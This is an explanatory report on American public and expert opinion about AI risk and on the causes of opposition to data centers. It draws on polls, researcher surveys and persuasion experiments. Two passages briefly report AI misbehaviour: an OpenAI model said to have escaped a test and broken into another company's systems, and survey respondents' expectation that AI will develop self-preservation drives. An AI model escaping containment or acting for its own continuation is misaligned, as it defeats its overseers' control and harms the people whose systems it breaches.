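The measured pace is far quicker. METR, the organization that runs the benchmark, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that publicly available models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Those figures are for tasks that models complete half the time, and METR had introduced harder tasks since the spring, so they are only loosely comparable with its April figures. But if the length of task that models complete 80% of the time has grown at the same rate from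 the 1.5 hours measured in April, it will reach eight hours around January 2027, about three years earlier than the experts predicted and about ten years earlier than the public did.

These answers fit Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that people underestimate exponential growth. In a March 2026 poll, a slight majority also said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

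### How people rank AI's risks

Low expectations of AI have not made Americans relaxed about it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll, conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos, that asked about several possible consequences of AI's growth:

| Possible consequence | Share of Americans who see a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
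| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked highest among the risks three months after an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into another company's systems. Majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk of hacking and of job losses. The groups were more divided over extinction, which 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans called a high risk.

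Extinction ranks last on the list, but that doesn't show that people underrate it, because almost anyone who thinks carefully about these risks would consider extinction less likely than a hacked computer. About as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%).

### Why polls on extinction disagree

Other polls give very different impressions of how many Americans fear that AI will end humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September poll of more than 2,000 adults for Politico. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. YouGov asked about technology in general.

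| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landymore, on the Politico poll | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| ABC News | "High risk" of human extinction due to AI's growth | 33% |
| Jain | "Likely" that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
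| Landymore, on the Politico poll | "Almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | 17% |

Polls that word the question differently can get different results even when opinion is the same. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 put the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, 40 put it at 10% and 30 put it at 60%. If a pollster asks whether extinction is likely, 30 will say yes. If the pollster asks whether there is at least a moderate chance of it, the 40 in the middle may also say yes, for a total of 70.

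"High risk" is more ambiguous than "likely", because a risk can be called high when the outcome would be severe, even if it is improbable. Many people would call a 10% chance of rain low but a 10% chance of a plane crash extremely high. Questions about concern have the same problem, since someone who is "very concerned" about extinction may think it is likely, or unlikely but terrible. A person can also be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to.

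Party differences also depend on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of destruction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider gap in a poll from the same month on AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious.

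Even when surveys ask for a number, the answers can depend heavily on the format of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute found this when it surveyed the public as well as running a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee wrote that the tournament's organizers were "all pretty surprised by the magnitude of the effect". The employee thought the experts in the tournament were less susceptible, because most had already formed a view.

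All this makes it risky to say that the public fears extinction more or less than experts do. The share of people who call the risk high in a poll can't be compared with the probability that researchers give in a survey. A third of Americans could call the risk high without the average American putting it at 33%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, because it put the same question to the public, experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. Each group estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. So the public does seem to underrate serious harm from AI, compared with people who study it or forecast well. But the harm in this question is closer to an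 air crash or a huge cyberattack than to human extinction.

### What researchers believe

The best-known figures on extinction come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. About half of them answered a question on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median answer was 5%, as Hoes and Gilardi noted, but the answers varied widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

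These researchers answered three years ago, before most of the models people now use existed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions another round in 2024, with results "coming soon".

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He argues that their framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

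In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the answers of 4,260 AI researchers around the world to an open-ended question, asked in mid-2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risks, while another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under human control. Malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common answers. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a British government survey. The two groups largely agreed on specific harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest.

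The 3% that O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to the emphasis on extinction is compatible with the 5%. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% reflects what comes to researchers' minds first, while the 5% is an estimate that most of them had probably never written down before they were surveyed. In both surveys, most of the people who could have responded didn't, and O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of under 8%.

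*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Even so, 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

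The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments. Of the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, like staying switched on. Field infers that AI safety researchers need to explain their concepts better. That may be right, but skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who already find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The sample was small, and most of its safety researchers came from one fellowship program.

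Another source of disagreement is how capable people expect AI to become. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts for the probability that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

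METR and others can measure how fast AI is approaching the second scenario, but nobody can measure the 2% or the 10%. So someone who dismisses catastrophe because they think AI has stopped improving is mistaken about AI's progress, though nobody can test their opinion about catastrophe itself.

Surveys about "catastrophic" AI risks can sound far more alarming than other surveys if readers assume the word means mass death. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within about five years. The study counted more than $100 billion of damage or a collapse of privacy as catastrophic, as well as disasters that kill over a million people, so these estimates are not the chances of mass death.

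### Which beliefs can be called false

Kauk notes that researchers' answers to the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%, so an ordinary person can give almost any probability of extinction and find experts who agree. At least some of those experts must be badly wrong, but nobody can yet show which. Insurers can check a 5% estimate of house fires against thousands of houses, but humanity has only one future, and its survival would be consistent with a risk of either 1% or 20%.

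Chatbots' answers may obscure this disagreement. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are mostly repeating what humans have written, including published polls of experts, and that their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

Beliefs about what experts think are easier to check. It is false both that no serious researcher is worried and that experts agree on doom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. It also reports that 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every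 task. By contrast, Field cites Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, who puts the chance at effectively zero.

No pollster seems to have asked Americans directly what share of AI researchers worry about extinction, so nobody knows how common either mistake is. The closest evidence is from the Politico poll, in which 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt. That belief is partly about motives, which are hard to check, and a chief executive may well be sincere and also care about the share price. The belief is false if extended to everyone who gives such warnings, because many of them have no product to market.

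### Trump and the "hoax"

President Trump made this broader claim in September 2026, when he called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". Plenty of experts would agree that AI will not destroy humanity, but calling the warnings a hoax accuses the people who give them of lying. There is good evidence that these people are sincere, though they could all be wrong. Bengio is an academic, and according to Landymore, a researcher quit Anthropic that same month and said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

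Trump soon went from denying the danger to accepting that it needed some management, though his policy changed less than his language. Two weeks after the remark he met technology executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, ABC News reports, and in October he created an AI task force. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But later that month Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

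In the Politico poll, 60% of his own voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, which suggests that most of them had never shared the original view.

### Changing people's estimates

People's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can change quickly. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk based on the book. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar rose from 50% to 70%.

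The rise is smaller than it sounds. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved by one step, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

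The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. Their question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, while the researchers' question did not. About half of the 180 people present completed both surveys, there was no comparison group, and some may have felt obliged to give a higher number after the talk. The study therefore can't show how the same talk would affect a random sample of Americans.

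It also can't show whether the audience ended up better informed. Their estimates moved further from the researchers' median, but that median may be too low. Researchers had disagreed on the question almost as widely as possible, yet the share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% before the event to 28% an hour later.

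## Whether false beliefs drive the opposition to data centers

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly in the United States. In August 2025, 42% of Americans told the news site Heatmap that they would oppose a data center near where they live. A year later the figure was 75%, according to Heatmap's *75% of Americans Now Oppose Local Data Center Development* (2026). If false beliefs about water use produced this opposition, correcting them should reduce it, but people who object to something else may accept every correction and remain opposed.

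### How fast opposition grew

Heatmap has polled Americans on data centers four times with the same question. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, to 71% that spring (Gizmodo, *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*), and then to 75%. More than six in ten Americans are now strongly opposed. Opponents outnumber supporters in both parties, by 75 percentage points among Democrats and 43 among Republicans, and by 63 points among rural voters.

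Three other series show the same trend: Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), which covers registered voters; the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026); and Politico's *Poll* (2026). Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* has only one reading so far.

| Series | Where the data center would be | Opposed at first | Opposed most recently |
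|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Near home | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Change Research | Local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Local area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Politico | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |
| Gallup | Local area | 71% (March 2026) | |

Measured opposition differs partly because some pollsters make it easier to take no side. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center. In Politico's July poll, 41% were opposed and 24% in favor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), so about a third took neither side. Almost everyone Gallup interviewed chose one. Changes in one pollster's results over time are therefore more informative than gaps between pollsters.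 Those gaps also make it hard to say whether opposition has peaked. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from late November, has a lower figure than Heatmap's, but it comes from a different pollster.

Gallup also found that 53% of Americans would oppose a nuclear power plant in their area. That opposition has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

### Taking opponents at their word

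The simplest explanation is that people oppose data centers for the reasons they give. Water comes up constantly in press accounts of local fights, as it did in Howell Township. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90% of public comments were negative, with water and power among the main complaints. People who speak at such meetings are unusually motivated, but people in national samples give similar answers.

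In April 2026 Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five brought up local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share brought up costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining concerns were about AI itself. In a survey of 3,200 adults for the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, the words opponents used most were "water," "resources" and "environment."

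Even if these answers fully explain the opposition, false beliefs may account for little of it. Fears of higher bills and turbine fumes are reasonable. In *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) asked 2,187 people for their biggest environmental concern about data centers. More than 45% chose electricity and 27% chose water. Clark et al. suggest that misleading early reporting exaggerated the water problem, but that the public is right to worry about electricity.

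If corrections about water changed the mind of every opponent who mentioned it to Gallup, opposition to data centers would fall from 71% to about 58%. This rough estimate could understate water's importance, since some people worry about it without mentioning it, or overstate it, since many of those who did mention it presumably have other objections and some live in places where the worry is justified.

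### Data centers as a stand-in

The other explanation is that people are angry about AI, or about the companies that make it, and data centers are the part they can act against. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centers a "proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself" and quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), which draws on a survey of 6,872 voters, describes them as a symbol of wider anxiety.

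Support for data centers seems to depend partly on what they are for. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports a poll of 2,007 adults by the firm Public First. Supporters of building more American data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage outnumbered opponents by 18 points. For data centers that train AI models, opponents were ahead by two points. Concern about water alone wouldn't explain this gap unless people assumed that the AI sites would use more of it, which is quite possible because the question didn't give the buildings' size or water use.

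People may oppose data centers because they distrust companies, even if they have no view on whether AI is dangerous. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026), a memo from the center-left think tank Third Way, describes an online focus group of 100 swing voters. Participants doubted that the promised jobs and tax revenue would appear, and most thought Sam Altman's testimony to Congress was untruthful. One said he was "selling his own medicine." Sagatelova and Becker conclude that opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government, though they acknowledge that a group of 100 people can't establish this for the whole country.

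How close people live to a data center doesn't help to choose between the explanations. A Pew Research Center report cited by Fortune (2026) found that people who live near a data center have about the same opinion of these facilities as everyone else. If personal experience of noise or dry wells were the main cause, neighbors should be more hostile. But most people who believe that data centers drain wells learned it from the news, which reaches people everywhere.

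### Why stated reasons can't settle it

Because of motivated reasoning, dislike of data centers can cause false beliefs about them as well as result from those beliefs. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 residents about a proposed site. Sixty believe it will drain the town's water, and 50 of them oppose the site. Of the other 40, ten oppose it. Opposition is 60% overall, but 83% among those who hold the belief and 25% among those who don't.

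The original poll is consistent with two explanations. If the belief causes the opposition, correcting it should reduce opposition among believers to the 25% found among their neighbors who don't hold it, and total opposition would drop from 60% to 25%. If dislike of AI companies causes both the belief and the opposition, correcting the belief would leave total opposition at 60%, and people would give the pollster a different reason next time.

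The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 Americans designed by the Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. The relationship was about half as strong after Ansolabehere accounted for people's expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, so much of the apparent effect of price beliefs seems to have come from other opinions that go with them.

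Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as anything else he measured. But this may not explain much, because saying that a data center would make the community a worse place to live is almost the same as saying that you oppose it.

The way researchers ask also affects which reasons people give. When opponents in the National Security Institute's survey answered in their own words, they wrote about water. But when the institute listed five factors, including AI development, and asked how far each had influenced their judgment, close to 80% said all five had. People may leave AI out of a written answer because it seems too obvious to mention, or they may tick it on a list because that takes little effort.

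### What rose along with opposition

Growing fear of AI doesn't seem to be driving the growth in opposition to data centers. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, which is not a statistically significant change. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

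*The opposition to data centers* (2026), by Public First, reports that more Americans saw data centers as a drain on resources in July than in January, based on polls Public First ran for Politico. AP-NORC found a similar increase in concern about AI's environmental impact over a longer period. The timing therefore fits somewhat better with news about water and bills turning people against data centers than with a rising fear of AI. But many Americans already distrusted AI in 2025, and they may have started to oppose data centers only when campaigns and news stories linked them to AI.

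Public First itself disagrees with this reading. Its head of research, Seb Wride, says the opposition is "not just because of concerns about water and energy use" and reflects growing concern about AI in general. Public First found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers than other people. This correlation has the same problem as the one between opposition and beliefs about water.

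Many people who are comfortable with AI still oppose having a data center nearby, so fear of AI can't be their main reason. In Annenberg's summer survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who never used AI, even though the heavy users were much more hopeful about what AI would do for the country. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulation, but only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home.

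Partisanship is probably part of the explanation too. Between January and July, opposition in Politico's polls rose from 33% to 53% among Kamala Harris voters, but only from 26% to 33% among Trump voters. E&E News reports that answers to an earlier Politico poll changed noticeably when the question linked data centers to the president. Democrats who turn against data centers because Trump likes them may then adopt the claims about water too.

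Two studies have compared public attitudes toward data centers and other large facilities, and they reached opposite conclusions. In November 2025 Ansolabehere asked about four kinds of local project and scored the answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Petrochemical plants scored 0.37, data centers 0.51, car factories 0.57 and e-commerce warehouses 0.61. He concluded that Americans judge data centers as they judge other industrial projects. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a later randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but that in evaluating a data center they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large."

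Both could be right about their own time. Ansolabehere's survey came before most of the growth in opposition, when people may have thought of a data center as another industrial building. In the August 2026 ITIF poll, opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by 20 points, while supporters of a local warehouse outnumbered opponents by 21. A general dislike of big buildings doesn't explain a difference that large.

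In April 2026, Change Research described data centers to some voters as powering technologies such as AI, and to others as places that store and process data. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with AI in the question and 51% without it. For local construction, the wording made almost no difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that opposition to data centers is really opposition to AI, because by then many voters probably thought of AI whenever they heard "data center."

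### Tests that gave people information

The most direct way to test whether beliefs drive opposition to data centers is to change the beliefs and see whether opposition changes. Four studies come close to doing this.

Clark and Halsey surveyed 2,247 registered voters for Caltech in December 2025. All respondents read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A randomly chosen third read nothing more. Another third read that this much water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, or supply seven typical golf courses for a month. The rest read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter for a month. More than 60% of each group opposed a local data center, and the comparisons made little difference.

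This result is weak evidence against some commentators' view that people object to data centers' water use because they don't know how much other things use. But the comparisons didn't correct a false belief. Clark and Halsey didn't ask what people had believed beforehand, and even the group without comparisons got the true figures. The comparison to seventeen swimming pools may also have alarmed some readers as much as the comparison to seven golf courses reassured others. With about 750 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about five percentage points.

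In May 2026 the Rainey Center told 1,010 registered voters something that many of them probably didn't know. It read them a statement that modern data centers recycle water as car washes do, that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years, and that some newer ones need very little water. Afterwards, 37% said they had become more supportive of data centers and 6% said they had become less supportive.

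These figures don't show how many voters ended up in favor, since a voter can become more supportive and still be opposed. The center didn't repeat its original question, and it had no comparison group that heard nothing. Its other results fit Masley's suspicion that respondents gave the answer they thought they should. 42% said they would be more supportive if offered upgrades to the local grid, and the eight arguments the center tested for building data centers all scored between 24 and 37 on its measure of net support.

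The statements were also one-sided. Evaporative cooling is still widespread, so a resident who concluded that data centers in general reuse their water for years would have replaced one misperception with another. The best-scoring argument contained a complaint about "a lot of lies" concerning data centers, followed by the claim that new ones "bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid." Only about a third of planned data centers are expected to generate their own power.

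Third Way asked Americans whether they would support data centers in their state if the buildings used no water and didn't pass electricity costs on to customers. Sagatelova and Becker report that 43% would support them and 41% would oppose them. Correcting false beliefs about water and bills can't win more support than this, since real data centers do use some water and may raise some bills. If respondents accepted the premise, false beliefs on these two subjects can't explain why the 41% were opposed.

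Respondents may not have accepted the premise, since someone who thinks technology companies lie could easily hear "uses no water" as another company promise. The question was also about a data center anywhere in the respondent's state, and opposition is usually lower when the site might be far away. The survey didn't include the same question about ordinary data centers, so nobody can say how much difference the two conditions made.

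Other polls suggest that conditions do matter. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens if AI companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. A February poll for the campaign group Climate Power found that voters supported data centers powered by clean energy by 25 points and opposed those powered by fossil fuels by 16 (*NEW POLLING*, 2026). These results suggest that many people's concerns about bills and pollution are sincere. But the polls tested changes to the projects, so they don't show whether correcting false beliefs about an existing project would change people's views of it.

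The National Security Institute asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% wanted more than $1 million. So most of them were not opposed on principle, though some clearly were. The question was hypothetical, and nobody had to act on their answer.

The best-designed of the four studies is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), though it had no questions about data centers. It randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of four short texts or no text. Two texts said that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings. The other two said that AI's electricity use could rival that of whole countries, such as Ireland. One text of each kind cited a scientist and the other cited a news article.

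People then placed their views on scales from −100 to 100. Compared with the group that read nothing, the positive texts raised people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points, and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4 points. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, falling by 4.2 points after the positive texts and rising by 5.4 points after the negative ones. The rise was statistically significant. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, though the paper's abstract lists it as an effect of the positive texts.

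Views on regulation moved only about a fifth as far as beliefs about the environment. The effect was small but probably not zero, and people had read only one paragraph. The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of what AI will do to humanity by 10.5 points. This supports part of the case for correcting false claims, because it shows that believing bad news about AI's energy use can be a cause of disliking AI as well as a result. However, none of the texts corrected a mistake or mentioned water, and voting to keep a data center out of one's town is different from supporting a regulation.

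### Corrections on other subjects

In better tests on older controversies, people have usually accepted the correction but kept their opinion. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the country, and those who overestimate most tend to be the most hostile to immigration. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin gave some respondents the true figure in a series of survey experiments, reported in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019). Those respondents' estimates became more accurate, but their views on immigration hardly changed.

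In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan and colleagues found that fact-checks of Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but had little effect on how they felt about him. The study measured opinions of a candidate, not of a policy, and voters can have many reasons to like a candidate who gets a statistic wrong.

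There are exceptions. In a second experiment on welfare, Kuklinski and colleagues asked people what share of the federal budget went to welfare and what share should. The researchers then told some participants the real figure, which was lower than most people's preferred share. The participants who were told became less keen on cuts. A correction may work better when it shows people that the world is closer to what they want than they had thought. This would be the case for a resident who would accept a data center that used no more water than a golf course, and who learns that the proposed one would use less.

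Opinions on data centers may also be easier to change than opinions on immigration or Trump, because they are newer. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few Americans say they know a lot about data centers. About 10% of Clark and colleagues' respondents supported both banning data centers and building one in their own county. Views that shifted by 33 points in a year could presumably shift back, although the growing share of strong opponents makes this less likely.

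People also have to believe whoever corrects them. Route Fifty's *Water, electricity remain major data center concerns, survey says* reports that only one in five residents trust local officials to give accurate information about a proposed data center's impact, while 57% trust independent environmental organizations. Brodeur and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether a correction came from a scientist or a journalist, but they didn't test corrections from a technology company.

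### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would survey residents of towns where a company has proposed a data center whose expected water use is known. Researchers would ask residents how much water they think the data center would use, compared with the whole town, and how sure they are. They would then randomly give half the residents the true figure, from a source most people trust, and give the other half a text of the same length on another subject. Finally, they would ask everyone whether they support or oppose the data center, check whether those who saw the figure believed it, and repeat the questions a month later. Inviting residents to sign a real petition would show whether any change in stated opinion extended to action.

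The key comparison is between people in the two halves who were confidently wrong at the start. If those who saw the correction believed it and opposition among them fell, the false belief was causing some of the opposition. If they believed it and stayed just as opposed, it wasn't. If they didn't believe it, researchers would learn more about trust than about how beliefs affect opposition.

To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, researchers would need a large study, with about 1,500 misinformed people in each half. If 40% of residents were misinformed, that would mean interviewing roughly 7,600 people. In the full sample, the same fall would be a change of only two points, far too small for an experiment the size of Caltech's to detect.

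To test whether people are really judging AI, the researchers could also describe one of four otherwise identical buildings to each person, varying what it is for and how much water it uses. These invented results show what they might find:

| Building | Opposed, if water matters most | Opposed, if AI matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Trains AI, uses a million gallons a day | 70% | 70% |
| Trains AI, uses no water on site | 45% | 65% |
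| Runs online banking, uses a million gallons a day | 65% | 45% |
| Runs online banking, uses no water on site | 40% | 40% |

The researchers would have to include dry districts as well as wet ones. In a district where a data center would take a third of the water, an accurate correction would show some residents that they had underestimated how much it would use, which could increase opposition.

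## Whether worry about one AI harm reduces worry about another

A person who learns from a news story that a nearby data center will supposedly drain the town's wells may then worry less about an AI catastrophe, or may start to worry about one. For about two decades, researchers have tested whether one worry reduces another, mostly in studies of climate change, and the larger studies have found little sign that it does. The largest experiments on AI also found little, but they tested whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms. The argument over water depends on whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction.

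### What headlines about extinction do

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

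In each study, three groups read five headlines with short lead texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

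The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. If extinction warnings distract people, the same headlines should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The results were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
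|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four tests would probably have come out significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for this.

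Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly significant. But the significant increase comes from Study 1, which had the vaguest question. Participants were asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, and Hoes and Gilardi later realized that the answers might combine how likely people thought the problem was with how bad they thought it would be. They separated the two in Study 2.

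The awkward result is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. It just misses statistical significance, but it isn't small, at nearly 5% of the scale compared with 7% for the main effect in Study 1. In Study 3, where more people answered the same question, the perceived impact rose slightly. The p-value in Study 3 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 is very unlikely among the Americans in that sample, but a fall of about 0.1 is quite possible. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and they may have reacted differently.

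The impact question may also be the least reliable of the three. People rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate harms, which is strange because human extinction would be far worse than harms such as deepfakes. Some of them may have rated the impact of extinction lower because they didn't expect it to happen.

Whatever they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. So these experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people much less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense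 of attention to present problems.

### The direction that matters for water

Researchers could test whether news about present harms reduces fear of a catastrophe by checking whether people who read about immediate harms rate existential risks lower than people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi asked both groups about existential risks. Their article charts every group's ratings in Study 3 but reports no test of this difference. They have deposited the data in a public archive, so other researchers could run the test without a new survey.

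Even that test might provide little evidence about data centers. The article's examples of immediate harms are biased decisions, deepfake pornography, misinformation and job losses. It doesn't mention water or electricity. Another article, which Gilardi co-wrote in 2024, counted AI's environmental effects among its immediate risks, according to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024). But readers could easily react differently to a story about biased software than to one about a dry well.

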